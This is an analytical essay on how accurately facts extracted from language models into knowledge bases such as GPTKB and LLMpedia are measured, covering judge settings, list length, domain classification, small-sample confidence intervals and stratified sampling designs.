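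The next increase, from 75.5% to 92.8%, is harder to attribute to the model, because the judge for version 2.0 wrote its own searches and was given a description of each subject. Hu and colleagues report that the true share drops to 80.0% without the description, with 10.3% plausible, 2.0% implausible and 7.7% false. These four figures equal the averages of the three judges compared without descriptions, so the 80% apparently includes the verdicts of Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed searches.

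A fairer comparison for the 92.8% is with the other two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 (76.2% true) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.9%). By that comparison, the description adds roughly 9 to 17 points to the share rated true, mostly by moving statements from "plausible" to "true".

The description could have this effect by leading the judge to the right pages, in which case the scores without it are too low. It could also supply part of the answer, in which case the score with it is too high. For example, one statement places Calusa Beach in Monroe County, Florida. GPT-5.1's description puts the beach in a state park in the Florida Keys, so a judge who knows that the Keys are in Monroe County hardly needs to search. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes.

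The checks done by people are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. Before building version 2.0, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list facts about 100 random subjects and checked 200 of the statements by hand, without descriptions. They found 83.5% true, compared with 75% in the manual check of version 1.5. With samples this small, chance could easily shift the 8.5-point gap by ten points in either direction. The GPT-5.1 statements also came straight from the model, whereas the merging program had garbled some of those in version 1.5. GPT-5.1 is probably more accurate than GPT-4.1, but by less than the 17 points in the table.

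### Why the smallest model scored highest

The same manual check covered two cheaper models, and the cheapest of the three had the highest accuracy.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements per subject (median) | 47 | 33 | 8 |
| True | 83.5% | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| True statements per subject (median × share true) | about 39 | about 23 | about 7 |
| Other statements per subject | about 8 | about 10 | about 1 |

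GPT-5-nano's three-point lead over GPT-5.1 could easily be due to chance. It is still surprising that such a small model keeps up, but the length of the lists mostly explains this. A model that writes eight statements about a town can stick to the country, the region and a few other facts that are easy to recall, while one that writes 47 also has to give founding dates, twin towns and former mayors.

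The models must also state what kind of thing each subject is, which is usually easy. This adds to the effect because these statements make up one in eight of GPT-5-nano's statements and one in 47 of GPT-5.1's. If they are always true, the other statements are about 84.6% accurate for GPT-5-nano and 83.1% accurate for GPT-5.1, so the gap between the models is half as large as it is for all statements.

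GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model, but it wrote four times as many statements as GPT-5-nano, and nearly three in ten of them were not true. GPT-5.1 lost much less accuracy by writing a long list. Even if its eight easiest statements were only as accurate as GPT-5-nano's, the other 39 would still be about 83% true.

Cohen and colleagues had found the same trade-off within a single model, GPT-3. Adding the "Don't know" examples cut its output from 12.5 to 10.2 facts per subject and raised accuracy from 77.5% to 82.9%. When they left out the examples and took three answers to each question, they got 22.2 facts per subject, of which 64.9% were correct. The least accurate setting therefore gave the most correct facts per subject, about 14.4, compared with about 8.5 for the most accurate setting.

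Accuracy therefore shows how far a reader can trust a statement, but it is a poor guide to how many facts the model can recall. The same is true of whole knowledge bases. Version 2.0 is more accurate than version 1.5 but contains fewer true statements (about 36 million, compared with about 75 million), partly because its run ended early.

### Other bulk extractions

Cohen and colleagues report much higher accuracy for GPT-3 than the 31% in version 1 of GPTKB, which was built from GPT-4o-mini, a newer and stronger model. With their full procedure, LMCRAWL, 83.3% of the facts about 100 subjects were correct, as were 91.5% of the facts about 20 very famous subjects, such as Aristotle and Canada. People checked all of these facts and did not have the option of labeling a fact "plausible".

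The procedure also made a large difference. With its simplest form, only 54.6% of the facts about the 100 subjects were correct. Besides allowing "Don't know", the full version asks each question in several wordings and keeps an object only if the model gives it for at least two of them, a filter that GPTKB doesn't have.

In *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, Parović, Li and Du (2025) used a different filter, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe). Working only from memory, the model writes a list, such as an author's books, then writes questions to check each entry, answers them separately and revises the list. The researchers used two open models to build knowledge bases about books and landmarks, then looked up the resulting names in Wikidata.

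| | Names without CoVe | Found in Wikidata | Names with CoVe | Found in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Llama 3.1 70B | 53,049 | 42.5% | 26,466 | 52.4% |
| Books, Qwen2.5 72B | 87,050 | 28.1% | 33,589 | 41.1% |
| Landmarks, Llama 3.1 70B | 45,916 | 37.1% | 22,225 | 43.2% |
| Landmarks, Qwen2.5 72B | 99,947 | 27.4% | 65,090 | 30.9% |

The filter raised the share of names found in Wikidata in every case, but again left fewer names. For books, Llama's run with CoVe contained about 13,900 names that are in Wikidata, compared with 22,500 without it.

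These shares don't measure accuracy, because a real book counts as an error if Wikidata lacks it or spells its title differently, and whether the model named the right author doesn't affect the count. In version 1.5 of GPTKB, only 43% of the subjects are in Wikidata, but Hu and colleagues could verify that 85.3% exist. Similarly, the true share of real books and landmarks is probably well above the figures in the table.

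The largest extraction outside GPTKB is LLMpedia, a set of about a million articles that Saeed and Razniewski generated with gpt-5-mini. For each sampled article, gpt-4.1-nano extracts up to ten claims, checks them against the Wikipedia article on the same subject or pages from 133 selected websites, and marks each one as supported, refuted or undecided.

The revised paper lowers the share of claims that Wikipedia supports from 74.7% to 68.4%. Another 1.2% were refuted, and 30.5% were undecided. These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 subjects, 567 of which had a Wikipedia article. For subjects without one, the selected websites supported 57.6% of the claims.

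Two other models wrote about 120,000 articles each, so the models can be compared on the same subjects, with the same judge and evidence. The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Subjects | gpt-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by all three models | 88.6% | 85.8% | 79.1% |
| From each model's own articles | 78.6% | 77.6% | 64.5% |

Accuracy depends about as much on the choice of subjects as on the choice of model. On the shared subjects, the best and worst models are 9.5 points apart. Gpt-5-mini's accuracy falls ten points when the sample moves from the shared subjects to its own, and another ten in the random sample from all million articles.

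gpt-5-mini's accuracy in the random sample is 97.1% when undecided claims are excluded. Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model is still mostly right about obscure subjects, and that claims go undecided because the evidence doesn't cover them. Their example of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics supports this, since Wikipedia confirms four of ten claims about it and the selected websites confirm nine.

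But that is a single article, and across the random sample the selected websites supported only 56.5% of the claims, even though the calculation excludes subjects with no usable pages on those sites. In a companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski more cautiously describe the undecided claims as either obscure knowledge or plausible invention. The accuracy of gpt-5-mini in this sample could therefore be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

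### The comparison with MMLU

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with the 75% of statements judged true in version 1.5, and conclude that the model's factual accuracy is lower than common benchmarks suggest. The contrast is a useful warning against treating an exam score as the chance that a recalled fact is right, but the two figures measure different things.

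MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Some require reasoning as well as knowledge, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. In GPTKB the model chooses which statements to make and has to produce the object of each one, and the score is the share of statements that a judge can confirm. Most of the entities it describes are people, films, companies and other things that academic exams rarely cover. In a random sample of 1,000 of these entities, 0.2% fell under science and none under mathematics in Ghosh and colleagues' classification.

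Several of these differences widen the gap without any difference in knowledge:

- **Guessing.** A model that knows 86.9% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 90.2% with four options.
- **Undecided statements.** The 75.5% counts plausible statements as wrong. If they are all true, accuracy is 80.5%.
- **Merged predicates.** If the merging program caused all the meaningless predicates in Ghosh and colleagues' sample of errors, it cost the model about four points of accuracy.
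- **Missed evidence.** If a judge recognises 83% of true statements and passes 6% of false ones, a model with a real accuracy of 90.2% will appear to have 75.5%. The judge in the CREATE benchmark was worse than that at recognising true statements.

People who checked 100 statements from version 1.5 by hand found 14 false ones, where about ten would be expected at an accuracy of 90.2%. The sample is too small to rule out 90.2%, but it gives no reason to think that the judge's mistakes explain the whole gap.

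MMLU, however, counts questions the model can't answer, while GPTKB allows the model to leave out whatever it doesn't know. A model that left out the right things should score higher in GPTKB than on an exam about the same facts. GPT-4.1 evidently states many things it should have left out, and an exam that requires an answer to every question can't measure this tendency.

The contrast is even weaker for LLMpedia. Saeed and Razniewski put gpt-5-mini's 68.4% more than 21 points below its MMLU score, but the undecided claims alone are enough to close that gap. On the subjects that all three models covered, which are mostly well known, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of gpt-5-mini's claims, close to its MMLU score. This fits Saeed and Razniewski's view that benchmarks favour familiar subjects, but familiar subjects also have longer Wikipedia articles, in which a judge can confirm more claims, and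 that would explain the result equally well.

To show that multiple-choice exams overstate what a model knows, researchers would have to test the same facts with and without answer options. They could turn a sample of GPTKB statements into four-option questions and compare the model's answers with what it had written unprompted. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Saeed and Razniewski did this.

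## What counts as a domain

Version 1.5 of GPTKB, drawn from GPT-4.1, contains the statement (Ohio's 7th congressional district, currentRepresentative, Max Miller). The website of the Office of Congressman Max Miller, *Welcome to Ohio's Seventh District*, confirms that this is true. The statement could reasonably be classed under places, politics or persons, and someone has to decide which before it can count towards a domain's accuracy.

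A researcher can sort statements by subject, by predicate, or by the topic of a question made from the statement. If the statement is (Ohio's 7th district, currentRepresentative, Max Miller), sorting by subject puts it under places, because a congressional district is an area on a map. Sorting by predicate puts it under politics, because currentRepresentative is about who holds an office. Sorting by question topic depends on the wording. "Who represents Ohio's 7th district?" is about politics, but "Which district does Max Miller represent?" covers the same fact and could just as well go under persons. Sorting by subject has a similar weakness, since the model could have written the fact with Miller as the subject.

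GPTKB's full entry for *Ohio's 7th congressional district* has 26 statements. One gives the population as about 780,000, which is hardly a political fact, although the district exists only for elections. The domain of an error can be just as unclear. *Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) counts among GPT-4.1's errors the statement that William McKinley is the district's current representative, though the GPTKB entry lists him only as a previous one. Depending on how the statement is classified, this error could lower the score for places, politics or persons.

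| Statement | By kind of subject | By predicate | By topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ohio's 7th congressional district, currentRepresentative, Max Miller) | places | politics | politics or persons |
| (Ohio's 7th congressional district, population, about 780,000) | places | population | politics |
| (Robbie Ryan, birthDate, 1977) | persons | dates | film |
| (Suzhou Metro, annualRidership, over 500 million) | organizations or places | business | transport |

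Sorting by predicate also leaves many statements without a topic. The ten most common predicates in version 1.5 account for a fifth of all statements, and none belongs to politics, business, science or sports. The second most common, locatedIn, applies to a village, a football stadium or a laboratory.

### Seven domains that overlap

Ghosh and colleagues report GPT-4.1's accuracy for locations, persons, politics, organizations, science, business and sports. Locations, persons and organizations are kinds of things, while the other four are topics, so many statements fit two domains. For example, a statement about a senator fits both persons and politics, and a statement about any of the about 123,000 companies in version 1.5 fits both organizations and business.

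These overlaps affect a large part of the data. When Ghosh and colleagues listed the most common occupations for people of different nationalities, politicians and footballers were far ahead of all others. If statements about politicians and footballers go under persons, the politics and sports domains lose much of their material. If they go under politics and sports, the persons domain consists mainly of actors, writers, musicians and the like.

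The paper gives no rule for assigning statements to domains, so readers can't tell whether "sports" includes a footballer's birthplace. It also does not report whether a person or a model sorted the statements, or how many each domain contains.

The seven domains also have no obvious place for films, books, songs, albums and fictional characters, which together make up about 8% of the things in version 1.5. The accuracy figures suggest that the domains leave out some statements. Hu and colleagues found an accuracy of 75.5% for the knowledge base as a whole. Six of the seven domains score below that, and the seventh, locations, is only just above it. The seven domains can't average 75.5% unless nearly all their statements are about locations. Either the statements outside them are more accurate, or the overall and domain figures come from samples that differ by chance.

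### Ten domains without overlap

BeQu defines its domains only by the kind of subject. The ten domains are persons, animals, plants, locations, organisations, events, artifacts, works of art, scientific concepts and cultural concepts. Giordano and Razniewski drew Wikipedia articles at random and used Llama 4 Scout to keep only the subjects that belonged to exactly one domain. They continued until each domain had 100 subjects.

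BeQu puts all statements about a subject in the same domain. A footballer's birthplace and goals both count under person, statements about a football club under organisation, and statements about an election under event. BeQu therefore has no figures for politics, business or sports, so its results can't confirm or refute what Ghosh and colleagues report for those domains.

The strict rule makes the domains easier to interpret, but it removes subjects that don't fit clearly into one. A museum is both an organisation and a location, so Llama should reject it. The rule also depends on Llama classifying subjects correctly. Giordano and Razniewski compared Llama's ratings of how informative, unambiguous and suitable the subjects were with people's ratings, and found a difference of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. They report no such comparison for the domains.

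### What GPT-4.1's knowledge consists of

The model's own instanceOf statements give a first picture of the subjects in version 1.5. These are the ten largest classes:

| Class | Members |
|---|---|
| person | 1,061,852 |
| human | 138,840 |
| film | 123,021 |
| company | 122,847 |
| book | 112,188 |
| song | 103,824 |
| fictional character | 93,779 |
| album | 81,500 |
| city | 80,861 |
| village | 78,753 |

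The classes "person" and "human" have the same meaning, but the merging program failed to join them. Together they have 1.2 million members, or between 19% and 20% of the 6.1 million things if few belong to both. *Mining the Mind* gives the share as 41%, apparently by mistake, since 1.2 million is 41% of the 2.9 million things in version 1. The share of people may be somewhat above 20%, because GPT-4.1 also put people in classes such as athlete, writer and saint.

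The ten classes cover at most a third of the things in the knowledge base. The rest are spread over about 32,000 smaller classes, so sorting everything into a few domains requires deciding where thousands of classes belong.

Scholarly articles are the largest class in Wikidata, with 38% of all entries, followed by humans with 10% and astronomical objects with 7%. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web* that films, songs and fiction make up a much larger share of GPTKB than of Wikidata.

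Within each domain, GPTKB leans heavily toward the English-speaking world. In version 1.5, 44% of the nationalities recorded are American or British. About 32% of the cities and 22% of the companies are in the United States. Because so many of the places are American, an accuracy figure for places may not hold for those in Nigeria or Indonesia.

### How a footballer ends up under humanities

GPTKB also has a taxonomy, a model-generated tree that arranges the classes from general to specific. Ghosh and colleagues looked up a random sample of 1,000 things in GPT-4.1's taxonomy and found 60% under humanities, 23.8% under arts, 7% under business, 4% under technology and 0.2% under science.

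These shares are hard to square with the usual meaning of the word. GPTKB's *Humanities* entry lists subfields such as philosophy, rhetoric and comparative literature, and six in ten of the things GPT-4.1 recalls are surely not of that kind. The likely explanation is the way the taxonomy grows, which Hu and colleagues describe for version 1:

1. The model writes a small starting taxonomy of general categories, without seeing the classes in the knowledge base. GPT-4.1 chose mainly academic fields, such as science, mathematics, humanities and arts. It included no branch for people, places or sports.
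2. The model scores every class from 1 (most general) to 10 (most specific), and the program takes the general classes first.
3. For each class, the model sees the branches at the top of the tree and names the one that the class falls under. The program then repeats the question one level down, until no branch fits or there are none left.
4. The model adds the class at that point, with new classes in between if it wants them.

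When the model places the class "person", it has to choose between fields of study. The right answer is that none fits, since a person is not a kind of humanities, and "person" would then get its own branch. That is probably how "event" and "food" ended up beside the academic fields. But a model that looks for the closest match may well put "person" under humanities. "Footballer" is more specific and is placed later, so it would then go under humanities too.

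The paper doesn't show where these classes went, but the numbers support this explanation. All the branches other than humanities and arts hold 16.5% of the sample, which is too little to include all the people, even if those branches contained no companies, devices or foods. Most people must therefore be under humanities or arts. It is less certain where the places are. The environment branch, where they might be expected, looks too small at 1.9% to hold all the cities, villages, rivers and districts.

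The program places classes, not individual things, so one decision about "person" moves more than a million things. The 60% may come from a few such decisions. The links in the tree are also unreliable. In version 1, a Llama model labeled 64% of the links between a class and the class above it as correct. If errors were independent, all three links in a chain would be correct only 26% of the time.

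Ghosh and colleagues infer from the taxonomy that GPT-4.1 gives science and technology a prominent place when it organizes knowledge, although most of what it knows is in the humanities and arts. A simpler reading, based on the class counts, is that GPT-4.1 recalls many people, works, companies and places, and its starting taxonomy had no suitable branch for most of them.

### Three meanings of "science"

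The 0.2% for science means that two of the 1,000 things were in that branch. Yet Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy for seven domains, including science, where 70.6% of statements were true. That percentage requires a sample of at least 17 statements. Unless they used far more than the 100 statements per layer described in the paper, "science" must be much broader in the accuracy table than in the taxonomy.

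It probably includes living things. Version 1.5 contains thousands of statements that give 1753 or 1758 as the year a plant or animal species was first described. Carl Linnaeus published *Species Plantarum* in 1753 and the tenth edition of *Systema Naturae* in 1758, and modern botanical and zoological naming starts from these works. BeQu instead has separate domains for plants and animals, and its "scientific concept" domain also excludes scientists, universities and telescopes.

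The table shows where some typical subjects would most likely go. For the seven domains and the taxonomy, the placements are inferences.

| Subject | Seven domains | BeQu | GPT-4.1's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | persons or science | person | humanities |
| Plant species | science | plant | science or environment |
| Chemical reaction | science | scientific concept | science |
| Footballer | persons or sports | person | humanities |
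| Congressional district | locations or politics | location | humanities |
| Company | organizations or business | organisation | business |
| Film | none | work of art | arts |

### How the grouping changes the figures

An invented example shows how much can depend on the rule. Suppose a judge has checked 400 statements about footballers and politicians:

| Statements | Number | True |
|---|---|---|
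| Birthplaces and nationalities of footballers | 100 | 90 |
| Clubs, goals and transfers of footballers | 100 | 60 |
| Birthplaces and nationalities of politicians | 100 | 90 |
| Offices and election results of politicians | 100 | 70 |

Sorting the 400 statements by the kind of subject puts them all under persons, with an accuracy of 77.5%. Sorting them by predicate gives an accuracy of 90% for persons, 70% for politics and 60% for sports. Sorting them by topic gives 80% for politics and 75% for sports, with no statements under persons. The accuracy for sports differs by 15 points between the last two sortings, even though the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are the same.

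The rule for sorting doesn't change the overall figure, but the mix of statements does:

overall accuracy = the sum, over all domains, of (share of statements in the domain × accuracy in the domain)

In the example, half the statements are about birthplaces and nationalities. If these made up 80% and the other two kinds 10% each, overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 85%. That is 7.5 points higher, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of statement is unchanged.

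The mix of classes varies between the GPTKB versions, with "person" making up about 10% of entities in version 1 and 17% in version 1.5. The mix also depends on where extraction stops, because some classes, such as awards, become common only in later layers. But these differences can explain very little of the rise in accuracy from 31% to 75.5%. The best and worst of the seven domains for GPT-4.1 are about eight points apart, so moving a tenth of all statements from the worst to the best would raise overall accuracy by 0.8 points. Narrower groups could differ by more, as in the example.

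How a study draws its sample also affects the mix. A random sample of statements, like the one behind the 75.5%, gives more weight to subjects with many statements. For BeQu, Giordano and Razniewski first draw a subject and then one of its statements, so a village with eight statements counts as much as a city with 80.

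## Accuracy in seven domains for GPT-4.1

Ghosh and colleagues divided the judge's verdicts on GPTKB version 1.5 into seven domains. Accuracy was highest for locations and lowest for sports. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of statements judged true, excluding those judged plausible.

| Domain | True | Plausible | False | True, leaving out plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
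| Locations | 75.7% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 81.2% |
| Persons | 74.2% | 6.5% | 19.3% | 79.4% |
| Politics | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Organizations | 72.2% | 7.8% | 20.0% | 78.3% |
| Science | 70.6% | 5.6% | 23.8% | 74.8% |
| Business | 68.9% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 75.0% |
| Sports | 67.5% | 8.4% | 24.1% | 73.7% |

Ghosh and colleagues say places and people are at the top of the table because a great deal has been written about them. Business and sports are at the bottom, they say, because facts about them go out of date, so a model would need current data to be trustworthy on them. Politics has the highest false share of the seven domains and nothing in the plausible column. They suggest that GPT-4.1 mirrors "the polarized, binary nature of political discourse" and therefore makes confident statements that are often wrong.

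These explanations hold only if the differences are real. The table presumably uses the same sample as the paper's other accuracy figures, about 1,000 statements, with 100 from each layer of the knowledge base. When that sample is divided among the domains, sampling error can shift a figure by several points, even if the judge is equally reliable in every domain.

### Eleven statements about politics

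The paper doesn't report how many statements each domain contains, but the percentages for politics strongly suggest that the number there is 11 or a multiple of 11. With 11 statements, 8 true and 3 false would give the reported 72.7%, 0% and 27.3%. Below 128 statements, only multiples of 11 give these percentages after rounding.

This is an inference based on the assumption that the percentages come from unweighted counts. Hu and colleagues used a weighted average across layers for the overall figures in version 1, and a weighted percentage can take almost any value. If the domain table is weighted too, the argument from multiples of 11 fails, although an empty column would still suggest a small sample.

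The uncertainty in such a small sample is large. Researchers usually express it as a 95% interval, a range computed in such a way that it contains the real value in about 95% of samples. The textbook version, called the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed share and n the number of statements. It breaks down for the plausible column in politics. With p = 0 the second term vanishes, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 11 statements had proved that no political statement could ever be merely plausible.

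Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, show the same failure at the other end of the scale. In one of their examples, all of the first 30 statements checked are correct, so the Wald interval puts the accuracy at exactly 100%, when it is really 90%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which moves the centre towards 50% and never shrinks to nothing:

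- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 correct statements out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%, which includes the real value. For politics, with 8 correct out of 11, the centre is 66.8% and the half-width is 23.4 points, so the real accuracy could be from 43% to 90%. The observed plausible share is zero, but the real share could be as high as 26%.

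The next table repeats the calculation for larger multiples of 11. The last column gives the chance of seeing no plausible statements if politics has the same share of them as the rest of the knowledge base (between 5% and 7%).

| Statements about politics | 95% interval for accuracy | Chance of no plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 43–90% | 45–57% |
| 22 | 52–87% | 20–32% |
| 33 | 56–85% | 9–18% |
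| 110 | 64–80% | under 1% |

A sample of 11 statements would therefore contain no plausible ones about half the time. Their absence would be striking only in a sample of 50 or more. The high false share is no more surprising, because 19.5% of statements in the whole knowledge base were judged false, and at that rate 37% of samples of 11 would include three or more false ones. If the judge had marked one of the three false statements as plausible, politics would have had 9.1% plausible and 18.2% false. Those would be the highest plausible share and the second-lowest false share of the seven domains, leaving no unusual result to attribute to polarization.

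A larger sample would not support the claim either, because "plausible" describes the evidence, not how sure GPT-4.1 was. The prompt requires bare statements in every domain, so GPT-4.1 gives the population of a village and the party of a senator in the same form, without hedging. An empty plausible column means only that the search results were enough to confirm or refute every political statement in the sample. That is likely if most of the statements were about who held which office and when, since such facts are well documented and have one right answer.

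Calling William McKinley a current congressman is a mistake with no partisan content. Ghosh and colleagues attribute errors like this one to confusion with related things. Testing for an effect of polarization would require comparing political statements that parties dispute, such as what a law achieved, with ones they don't, such as when it was passed.

Politics is also third in the table by share of true statements. It falls to last if plausible statements are excluded (72.7%, against 73.7% for sports) or counted as correct. So even its rank depends on its lack of plausible statements, which may be due to chance.

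### Whether the ranking could be chance

The same method works for the other rows, but less reliably. For each of the other domains, the smallest sample that yields all three percentages is much larger than 11.

| Domain | Smallest sample that fits | True statements | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 103 | 78 | 67–83% |
| Persons | 275 | 204 | 69–79% |
| Politics | 11 | 8 | 43–90% |
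| Organizations | 90 | 65 | 62–80% |
| Science | 126 | 89 | 62–78% |
| Business | 74 | 51 | 58–78% |
| Sports | 83 | 56 | 57–77% |

The samples add up to 762 statements, which would fit within a total of about 1,000 and leave some for other subjects. Larger samples would also match the percentages, but the total leaves little room for them. The sample size for persons is the least certain. A sample of 31 gives 74.2%, 6.5% and 19.4%, so if someone lowered the last figure to make the row add up to 100%, the sample may have been far smaller than 275.

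All seven intervals include the range from 69% to 76%, so GPT-4.1 could be equally accurate in every domain, at 72% for example, and still produce this table. A chi-squared test, which compares the spread of the seven results with the spread that chance alone would cause, gives 2.7 on 6 degrees of freedom for the counts above. If accuracy were the same in all seven domains, about 85% of samples would show differences at least this large.

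Locations and sports, the best and worst of the seven domains, differ by 8.2 points. This gap probably overstates the real difference, because chance in sampling tends to raise the highest score and lower the lowest.

If real accuracy were 72% in every domain and each domain had 143 statements (a seventh of 1,000), each result would have a standard error of 3.75 points, or a 95% margin of about 7 points either way (nearly 9 with 100 statements). By chance, the highest of the seven results would be about 77% on average and the lowest about 67%. The highest and lowest figures in the table are 75.7% and 67.5%, so the observed gap is slightly smaller than expected from seven equally accurate domains.

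An ordinary significance test is designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when a researcher picks two domains before seeing the results. If the researcher instead waits for the results and tests the best of the seven domains against the worst, the false alarm rate rises to about 44%.

The data support Ghosh and colleagues' reading better if it is taken as a claim about two groups, well-documented domains and fast-changing ones. Locations and persons, the well-documented domains, have 282 true statements out of 378 (74.6%), while business and sports, the fast-changing ones, have 107 out of 157 (68.2%). Pooling gives the comparison more statements, but a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven if the two groups were equally accurate. The grouping also came after the results. If it had come before them, politics would surely have been among the fast-changing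 domains, since officeholders change with every election.

The sample is too small to tell whether the domains differ in accuracy. With 103 statements about locations and 83 about sports, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 percentage points in favour of sports to 21 in favour of locations. If the real gap were 8.2 points, a study of this size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

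The number of statements needed follows from a standard formula:

statements per domain = 7.85 × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a test that raises a false alarm in 5% of cases and detects a real gap of the given size in 80%. For locations and sports the result is 7.85 × (0.184 + 0.219) / 0.082², or about 470.

| Comparison | Gap | Statements needed in each domain |
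|---|---|---|
| Locations and sports | 8.2 points | 470 |
| Persons and science | 3.6 points | 2,400 |
| Locations and persons | 1.5 points | 13,100 |

The number of statements needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many statements. The figures also assume a single comparison. Seven domains form 21 pairs, and keeping the risk of any false positive among them at 5% raises the requirement for an 8.2-point gap from 470 statements to about 900. Ranking all seven domains would take a very large study, and the order of adjacent domains in the table would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

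### The statements outside the seven domains

Taken together, the seven domains are 72.3% accurate by the inferred counts, below the 75.5% that Hu and colleagues found for the whole knowledge base. If both figures come from the same statements, the accuracy of those outside the seven domains depends on how many there are:

accuracy outside = (overall accuracy − share inside × accuracy inside) / share outside

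If the seven domains cover half of the sample, the rest must be about 79% accurate. If they cover 76%, as the inferred counts suggest for a sample of 1,000, the rest must be about 86% accurate. The domains cannot cover much more than 88% of the sample, because the rest would then have to be more than 100% accurate. Overlap between the domains complicates this calculation.

The rest probably includes creative works and fictional characters. GPT-4.1 may well be better at naming a film's director than a company's annual revenue. But creative works and characters make up only about 8% of the things in version 1.5, so they can hardly fill a quarter of the sample alone. Much of the remainder could be easy statements on no particular topic. If Ghosh and colleagues sorted statements by predicate, one such as (Merlion statue, instanceOf, statue) would belong to none of the seven domains, and about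 one statement in 15 has the predicate instanceOf.

The two figures may also come from different samples. Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 statements at random, while Ghosh and colleagues describe a draw of 100 per layer. The papers give different counts for the class "person", 1,077,803 and 1,061,852 members, which suggests they used different releases of the knowledge base. GPTKB's *Latest release* page lists an update to version 1.5, with better clustering, 23 days after the first release. If the samples are separate, chance would produce a gap of 3.2 points or more about one time in eight, so the statements about films and songs may be no better than the rest.

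The sample includes 100 statements from every layer, although the first few layers hold far fewer things than the later ones. Without a correction for layer size, well-known things near the start count far too much. This probably has little effect on the overall accuracy figure, since Ghosh and colleagues found no significant fall in accuracy from layer to layer. It could matter more within a domain. For example, the result for organizations might depend too heavily on a handful of American universities and government agencies.

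### How to sample for a comparison

Researchers have studied how to estimate the accuracy of knowledge bases, which they call knowledge graphs. *KGEval* (2016) argued for separate figures for each predicate, which show where a knowledge base is weak and help programs that combine answers from several knowledge bases. It uses links between facts to reduce the number that need checking. In its main illustration, verdicts on three of eight facts are enough to estimate that 75% are true. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (2019), Gao, Li and colleagues looked for ways to keep the number of human verdicts low while guaranteeing the quality of the estimate.

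Later work by Marchesin and Silvello follows the same plan. People check a small batch of statements, a program recomputes the interval, and both steps repeat until the margin of error is small enough, commonly 5 percentage points either way. At an accuracy of 72%, a 5-point margin requires about 310 statements and a 3-point margin about 860. To compare domains, a researcher can repeat the process separately for each one.

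That requires stratified sampling, in which the researcher divides the statements into groups, called strata, before drawing any. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes strata as non-overlapping groups whose members are more alike than the collection as a whole, for example in expected accuracy. To use the seven domains as strata, the researcher would first need a rule that assigns each statement to exactly one domain, even a statement about a senator's birthplace, which could fit more than one.

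Proportional allocation, the usual way to divide a sample among strata, gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the knowledge base. This works for estimating overall accuracy but yields too few statements from a small domain like politics. If politics supplied 11 of every 1,000 statements, a proportional sample would need about 43,000 statements to include 470 political ones. Drawing 470 from each of the seven domains takes only 3,290. Overall accuracy can still be estimated from this sample by weighting each domain's result by its share of the knowledge base.

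*LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) estimates the time needed to check statements by hand, using a model from earlier work that allows 45 seconds to identify a subject and 25 seconds to check a fact about it. Checking 3,290 statements takes about 64 hours if each has a different subject, but 36 hours if there are three statements per subject, because the checker identifies only a third as many subjects.

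Part of this saving is lost because statements about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together, for instance when the model has mixed up two towns. The second and third statements therefore add less information than a statement about a new subject. If their correctness has a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs 20% more statements for the same precision. The check then takes about 44 hours, still well below 64. For obscure subjects, however, checking a fact surely takes longer than 25 seconds.

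In this kind of cluster sampling, the researcher draws each subject with probability proportional to its number of statements, then draws up to three of those statements at random. The average of the subjects' scores is a fair estimate for the domain. The confidence interval must allow for the clustering, because the ordinary Wilson formula assumes that statements are drawn independently. Marchesin and Silvello give versions of the formula adjusted for both clusters and strata.

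Language models can reduce the work further, but they can't replace the people. Marchesin and colleagues had four models judge statements from memory, and the resulting accuracy estimates were off by up to 45%. DeepSeek-V3 recognized 82% of the true statements in a collection of sports facts but only 52% in a collection on mixed topics. If a researcher had such a model judge a million statements, the interval around the estimate would be very narrow, but the estimate would still be wrong.

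Marchesin and colleagues therefore use the models' votes only to sort subjects into strata, from those whose statements the models mostly accept to those whose statements they mostly reject. People then judge a sample from each stratum, so the models' mistakes can make the sorting less useful but can't bias the result. On real-world data, this cost 11% to 54% less than existing methods. Subjects could also be sorted this way within each domain, which would help separate a footballer's nationality from obscure details about a minor club.

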